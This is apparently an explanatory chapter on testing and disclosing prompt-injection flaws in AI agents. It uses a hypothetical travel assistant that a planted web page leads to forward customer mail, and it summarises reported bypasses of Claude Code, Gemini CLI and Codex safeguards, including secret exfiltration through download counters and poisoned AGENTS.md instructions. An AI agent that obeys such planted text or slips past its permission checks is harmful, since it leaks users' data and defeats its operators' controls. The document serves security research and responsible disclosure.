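The tester reran the old set-up instead of reusing September's 26 failures, because the harness might have changed since then. With approval off, the new model cut the failure rate from 60% to 15%. The 95% interval for the difference is 24 to 61 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the improvement.

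If the tester had counted only mail sent with approval on, instead of attempts to send it, both models would have scored zero. The provider could then have released a model that was no better and still pointed to a perfect result.

The provider's own harness needs a separate test. If the model's failures there fall from 9 of 40 runs to 2 of 40, the interval for the difference is 2 to 33 percentage points, so the real improvement could be large or very small. The tester should ask for more runs before either company writes that the new model fails a quarter as often.

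The zeros also depend on the tester declining every request, and customers may be less careful. Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts in general. If travel customers approved malicious requests as often, the old model would still send mail in roughly 56% of cases (60% attempted × 93% approved), and the new model in roughly 14%.

That is probably too pessimistic, because a request to forward mail to a stranger looks odd. But it is why the model change is worth having even after the approval step has scored zero. It also gives the travel company a reason to improve the prompt, for instance by showing the unfamiliar address in large type instead of asking "Allow this action?"

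Zero failures means little without many runs. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, the tester would need 299 runs without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The travel company can do those runs more easily than an outsider, and can use its own test copy without disturbing customers. It could then send the tester the counts and a sample of the logs.

The runs shouldn't all use the same page. A provider could train the model to recognise that page, perhaps without meaning to, and leave it just as likely to obey a reworded version. The tester could write ten versions and run each four times. This tests a wider range of wordings than 40 runs of one page, but results for the same wording tend to resemble each other, so an interval that treats all 40 runs as independent will be too narrow. The tester should also include some ordinary requests to send mail, because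 a model that refuses every such request would pass the security tests but be useless as a travel assistant.

Both companies should keep these pages and repeat the tests after publication. The provider can run them before it releases its next model, and the travel company can run them before it switches to any new model, including one from another provider. If the attempt rate climbs back from 15% to 50%, the approval step may still stop most of the mail, but the provider should hear about it. The tester can file a new report with the old reference number, so the provider can see that an earlier improvement has been lost.

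## Advisories, identifiers and publication

Even if the travel company and its model provider both have fixes by 6 December, somebody still has to tell the people who need the fixes. The law firm may be using an old version of the phone app, and a developer elsewhere may have built a similar assistant on the same model. An advisory tells these deployers what is wrong and what to do. A CVE identifier lets everyone confirm they mean the same flaw.

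### What a CVE adds to an advisory

A CVE is a numbered public record of a security flaw. It lists the product, the affected versions, the type of weakness and usually a severity score, and it links to the vendor's advisory. Many security teams use scanners that compare these records with a list of their installed software, so a flaw without a CVE may never appear in their results.

Organizations that the finder never contacted also use the CVE number to track the flaw. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* covers a flaw in Claude Code and lists Red Hat's own OpenShift Dev Spaces as shipping an affected version. Debian's *CVE-2026-12537* covers a flaw in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, and is marked "NOT-FOR-US" because Debian doesn't package that tool. Anyone who installed Gemini CLI on Debian from another source still has to update it.

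CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign CVE numbers, each for its own range of products. Google Cloud assigned the one for Gemini CLI, and GitHub assigned the one for Claude Code. A vendor that is its own CNA therefore decides whether to assign a number to its own mistake. A finder should ask the vendor first and can then ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which is also a CNA.

### Which agent failures fit a CVE record

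A vulnerability can get a CVE even if exploiting it starts with prompt injection. The official record for CVE-2026-54316, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), states that an attacker needs a way to get untrusted text into the agent's context. But it classifies the weakness as a "permissive list of allowed inputs", a mistake in the harness that Anthropic could correct. A finder who wants a CVE should request it for the faulty list, default or check, and mention the prompt injection only to explain how an attacker reaches that flaw.

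Without such a mistake, the case is harder. The Next Web places prompt injection in a "grey zone" for CVEs, because it comes from the model's behaviour and the remedies are only partial. Coding agents make it even harder to tell a vulnerability from intended behaviour, because they are designed to run commands. According to *NCC Group maps security gaps across AI coding agents* (Mitchell, 2026), a white paper by Alex Plaskett of the security company NCC Group tries to separate the two in Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

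A hosted service fits the record badly because its customers have no version to check, so a scanner can't help them. The travel company's website has only its current version, and a customer who reads that the flaw affected the site before 14 September has nothing to install. A notice is still worth publishing because the customer may want to search old mail for signs of theft.

A model's tendency to fail fits the advisory format even worse. If the old model forwards mail in 22.5% of runs and the new one in 5%, neither belongs under "unaffected". CVSS severity scores also have no metric for how often an attack works. A dated note in the model's documentation would be more useful to integrators, especially if it gives the failure rate and describes the test.

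### When a vendor fixes a flaw silently

Some vendors fix a flaw and tell nobody. In the Comment and Control case, for example, none of the three vendors had issued a CVE by the time Guan published. If the code is open source, attackers can study the fix while most deployers don't know they need it.

The finder should first check whether chance could explain the improvement. If the true rate were still 22.5%, ten clean runs in a row would happen about 8% of the time. The finder should also rerun the old version if it is available, since a new filter or model could have stopped the attack in both versions.

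Then the finder can ask for a notice:

> Our test page made version 4.2 of your app forward mail in 26 of 40 sessions, but version 4.3 did so in none of 40. Did you change something to stop this? If so, will you publish an advisory naming the first safe version and request a CVE for the app? Some of your customers may still be using 4.2 and not know they should update.

If the vendor refuses, the finder can take the same evidence to a coordinator and include both version numbers in their own article. The article should say that the failure stopped between those versions, which the tests support. It should not say that the vendor concealed a fix unless the vendor has confirmed making one.

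### Novee's findings in Claude Code

Elad Meged is a founding engineer at Novee Security, where he builds AI agents for automated penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). In July 2026 he disclosed flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and in August he gave the full account at Black Hat, a security conference. He had tested the agents in the vendors' own repositories with default settings. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that this meant no vendor could blame a user's configuration.

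In each case, the harness labelled something safe at one stage, and a later stage relied on that label while using more power than the earlier check had covered.

Meged broke Claude Code's GitHub Action three times. In the first attack, Anthropic's 23 command checks allowed an option as harmless text, but the program that received it used it as the name of another program to run, which let the attacker run any code. Anthropic responded by removing the agent's general access to the command line.

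The second attack used file-reading commands that Claude Code approved automatically. In his talk, Meged said Anthropic first replied that such reading was outside its threat model, but that it would be interested in a way to get data out. He found one, and Anthropic closed it.

The third attack used Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. Anthropic had approved the whole site in advance, so Claude Code could fetch any page there without asking. The site publicly counts downloads, so the attacker could make the agent's fetches encode a secret in those counts without sending anything to a server the attacker ran.

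Only the third attack matches CVE-2026-54316. MITRE's record, published on 23 June, covers versions from 0.2.54 up to but not including 2.1.163. It doesn't mention the first two attacks or name Meged, but the copy of Anthropic's advisory in GitLab's *Claude Code* (2026) thanks Novee. The advisory also says that people with automatic updates already have the fix and that everyone else should update.

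Press accounts make the flaws sound more serious than the CVE record does. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) calls them critical, while the CVE has a medium severity score of 6.0 out of 10. Both ratings could be fair, because the first attack let an outsider run code and the CVE covers only a way to leak data.

Microsoft (2026) found a separate flaw in the same GitHub Action, a leak that Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.128. A deployer who installed that version was still exposed to the download-counter attack and needed version 2.1.163.

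### Google's advisory and OpenAI's response

Google published an advisory for Gemini CLI on 24 April 2026, and the CVE followed 61 days later. The two documents, OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026), a copy of the advisory in a public database, and MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), differ in ways that matter to deployers:

| | Advisory (OSV) | CVE-2026-12537 (MITRE) |
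|---|---|---|
| Published | 24 April 2026 | 24 June 2026 |
| Flaws described | Automatic trust in a folder's settings; an ignored list of permitted commands | A malicious settings file |
| Severity | 10.0 (CVSS 3.1) | 10.0 (CVSS 4.0) |
| People credited | Elad Meged; Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security | Elad Meged; Devansh Batham |
| Advice | Update, then review each workflow | Update and follow a linked guide |

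The first flaw affected Gemini CLI when it ran unattended. It trusted any folder it opened, so a stranger could propose a code change containing settings that ran code. The second affected a mode that approves every action automatically. In this mode, Gemini CLI ignored the owner's list of allowed commands.

Help Net Security describes Meged's finding as a restriction that the operator had configured but the software didn't enforce. That fits the second flaw. Someone who relied on the CVE record alone would have learned about the problem two months late and missed this flaw, which the record leaves out. Witts also reports that the agent could read secrets held by the program that had started it, which neither document mentions.

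Sources also differ on the severity. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), a listing by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows 10.0 under version 4 of the scoring system but 7.8 under version 3, while the advisory gave 10.0 under version 3. A company that ranks flaws by the listing's version 3 score might put this one well down its list.

Google's instructions are better than those in many advisories because they say that updating isn't enough. Owners also have to decide whether each workflow reads text from strangers and, if it does, tighten it before marking the folder as trusted. Google also warns that some workflows may fail silently after the update. But safe and risky workflows both end up with the same trust setting switched on. A hurried owner could switch it on just to make the errors stop, which would restore the automatic trust that Google had removed. Google also calls the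 old behaviour "potentially risky", which is mild wording for a flaw with the highest possible severity score.

In OpenAI's case, the agent worked in two stages that shared a folder. The first stage handled text from strangers and could write to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that the more privileged second stage followed. Underhill reports that OpenAI separated the stages and documented the file as an untrusted input, but lists no CVE for the finding.

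Witts writes that the vendors have patched all the vulnerabilities, but OpenAI's change applies only to its own workflow. According to Underhill, the researchers warn that organisations with similar multi-stage workflows may still be vulnerable. Without a CVE to scan for, those organisations have to look for the shared folder themselves.

### Paying for one bypass at a time

Meged thinks Anthropic was right to pay him in every round and doesn't call its fixes lazy, but he objects that a bounty treats each finding as a separate bug. He told Help Net Security that when the same researcher keeps breaking the same part of the design, paying for each bypass creates a perverse signal: "it says 'we consider this closed' when the underlying exposure isn't."

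He would have the harness check again when it uses something, instead of relying on an earlier label. In the travel assistant, reading a mailbox and sending a message might each be safe. A check at the time of sending could detect that the message contains the customer's old mail and is going to an unfamiliar address.

Claude Code's earlier CVEs support him. In August 2025, OSV's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) described an overly broad list of "safe" commands. In February 2026, OSV's *Claude Code has a Domain Validation Bypass* (2026) described a faulty check on trusted web addresses. The download-counter flaw followed in June. All three flaws let Claude Code act without asking because Anthropic had approved too much in advance.

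Still, each patch closed a route that an attacker could have used that day. A redesign takes longer and can break customers' workflows, as Google's did, so it makes little sense to leave the first hole open until the redesign is ready. A vendor can pay for the bug report, patch the bug and list the pattern separately as design work.

Help Net Security quotes no reply from Anthropic to this argument. Anthropic seems to agree in part, because its bounty rules mention that a general fix is in progress for flaws that bypass Claude Code's permission prompt. Witts says Anthropic has introduced new security capabilities since the findings, but doesn't describe them.

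Meged contrasts this with Google, which he says called its change an "Update to the Trust Model". OSV's copy of the advisory doesn't include that phrase, and its title refers to "bypasses", but it does describe the change to folder trust. OpenAI also changed its design when it separated the two stages, though only in one workflow.

A finder who has bypassed the same control three times can send a short extra report that lists the earlier bypasses and names the assumption they all exploit. The bounty may not pay for this report, but it gives the vendor something to fix besides the latest bypass.

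### Does every injection need a private report?

Michael Bargury, a security researcher, thinks vendors ask for too many private reports. In mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he argues that nobody can fix prompt injection, and that blocking one prompt does little for users because someone will find another, often the same day. He also argues that calling the first one "fixed" makes defenders less careful.

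In his view, a successful injection shows the choice a vendor has made between an agent's power and its safety. Users need vivid examples to decide whether to accept that choice, and vendors are unlikely to hold back powerful features without public pressure.

He compares injections to malware. Operating systems that can run any program will always be able to run malicious ones, so researchers don't report each new variant privately to Microsoft or Apple. They publicly share its hash, a short fingerprint that lets security software recognise the file.

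Publishing a malware hash helps defenders without giving anyone the malware, but a planted instruction has no equally useful fingerprint because an attacker can reword it. Publishing a working example therefore mostly means publishing the text. The malware variants that researchers share are also usually ones that criminals already have, while a finder's test page may be new to everyone.

Bargury still supports private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture and for flaws that a vendor can fix. Those categories include all of Meged's findings and the travel company's approval setting. Once the company has changed that setting, it would learn almost nothing new from an eleventh wording of the hotel page, and the tester could add that wording to the test set without starting another embargo.

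The case for an embargo is strongest when customers can't protect themselves yet. If only the vendor can change a default, customers can do little except stop using the product, while attackers can start work immediately. Early warning is more valuable when a deployer can switch off a permission. Real attacks are a reason to end an embargo early. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had marked exploitation as "none" in both CVE records when GitHub and Google Cloud published them in June. But Microsoft says it began its own research after seeing injection attempts in public repositories, so finders shouldn't assume that nobody else is trying.

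### Embargoes when AI tools find the same flaws

In April 2026, people on oss-security, a mailing list about open-source security, discussed whether embargoes still make sense. Jeremy Stanley, who maintains and coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, was tempted to assume that anyone could repeat a discovery made with a language model. He also worried that AI companies train their models on what users type, so if one person mentions a secret flaw in a prompt, the model might help someone else find it.

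Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, disagreed. The lists allow embargoes of at most 14 days, and he doubted that even 90 days was long enough for a flaw to pass from a prompt into a newly trained model. He also argued that a discovery made with a small model on a home computer is easy to repeat, while one that costs Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars is not. He added that going public wouldn't reduce the work, because language models have made flaws cheaper to find much faster than they have made them easier to fix, and constant emergencies slow maintainers down.

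The next day, Stanley (2026) gave his practical reasons in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. His projects had so many private reports that people were breaking embargoes by accident. Developers were also using public AI services to write fixes for flaws that were supposed to be secret. If reports were public from the start, a wider group could help.

Stanley passed on three objections from colleagues: some business contracts promise to keep one customer's prompts away from others, new data takes about six months to reach a model, and using AI to search for flaws is still slow and expensive. He left the embargoes in place, but said he would keep reminding colleagues to use them only when necessary and to be careful with shared AI services.

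The argument about cost will probably become outdated first, since it depends on prices and on how good the tools are. Torvalds's complaint in May about people reporting the same Linux flaws with the same tools suggests that rediscovery is already common in some projects. There are signs of it with agents too, as the two Gemini CLI documents together credit three people, although those people may have reported different parts of the problem.

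The right length for an embargo depends partly on how likely someone else is to find the flaw. As a rough calculation, if that chance is 10% each month, the flaw has a 73% chance (0.9³) of staying undiscovered through a three-month embargo. At 40% a month, the chance falls to 22% (0.6³). Nobody knows these rates for a particular flaw, but a finder can tell the vendor which tool found it, how long the search took and roughly what it cost. A flaw found in ten minutes with a public chatbot justifies a shorter embargo than one that took a specialist six weeks. The finder should also keep the details out of any AI service whose terms allow training on them.

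### Publishing while one side remains unfixed

Suppose 6 December arrives and the travel company has turned approval on for everyone, but the provider has missed its November date. After any appeals, the tester can publish using this checklist:

1. **Start with what deployers should do.** Name the affected product, versions and settings, then the quickest protection. Include how to check for past attacks, and say whether updating is enough.
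2. **Say what is still unfixed.** Give the failure rate, the date of the test and the number of runs. Count attempts separately from completed actions.
3. **Withhold what an attacker could copy.** Leave out the planted text, the exact commands and any live test page. Readers still need to know where the text came from, what the agent did and which control failed. The vendors and the coordinator should have the full version.
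4. **Withhold less when a public patch already shows the flaw.** Secrecy then does little against a skilled attacker, though it may still slow down others. Meged gave his technical talk about six weeks after the Claude Code CVE, when deployers had had time to update.
5. **Let each company check its own part.** In the earlier schedule, the companies receive the draft on 23 November, 13 days before publication. They can correct facts and supply a statement, but they don't get to approve the conclusions.
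6. **Report positions in the companies' own words, with dates.** "Declined to fix", "hasn't fixed yet" and "didn't reply" mean different things. If a company has given two reasons, include both. Any guess about its motives should come out.
7. **Link the notices.** Include the CVE and both advisories if they exist, and state which flaws each one covers.

For the travel assistant, the opening of the article could read:

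> Until 14 September, a web page could make this travel assistant forward a customer's mail to a stranger. The company has since turned on approval before sending for everyone. Organisations that use the assistant should update the phone app, check that nobody has turned approval off, and look through mail sent before that date for addresses they don't recognise. The underlying model can still follow instructions in a web page. In September it forwarded test mail in 9 of 40 sessions in its provider's test harness. The provider told us on 1 December that it is testing a new version and has no release date. Developers who build agents on this model should require approval before the agents send anything to a new address. We are withholding the page's text because it may still work.

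The article needs an update when a company corrects a fact, releases a fix or changes its position, or when somebody assigns a CVE. If there is evidence of real attacks, the update should appear the same day and include any signs of attack that deployers can search for. Each change should carry a date and leave the old result visible. If the provider releases its new model in January, the tester can rerun the 40 sessions in the reference harness and put the new count beside the 9 from September.
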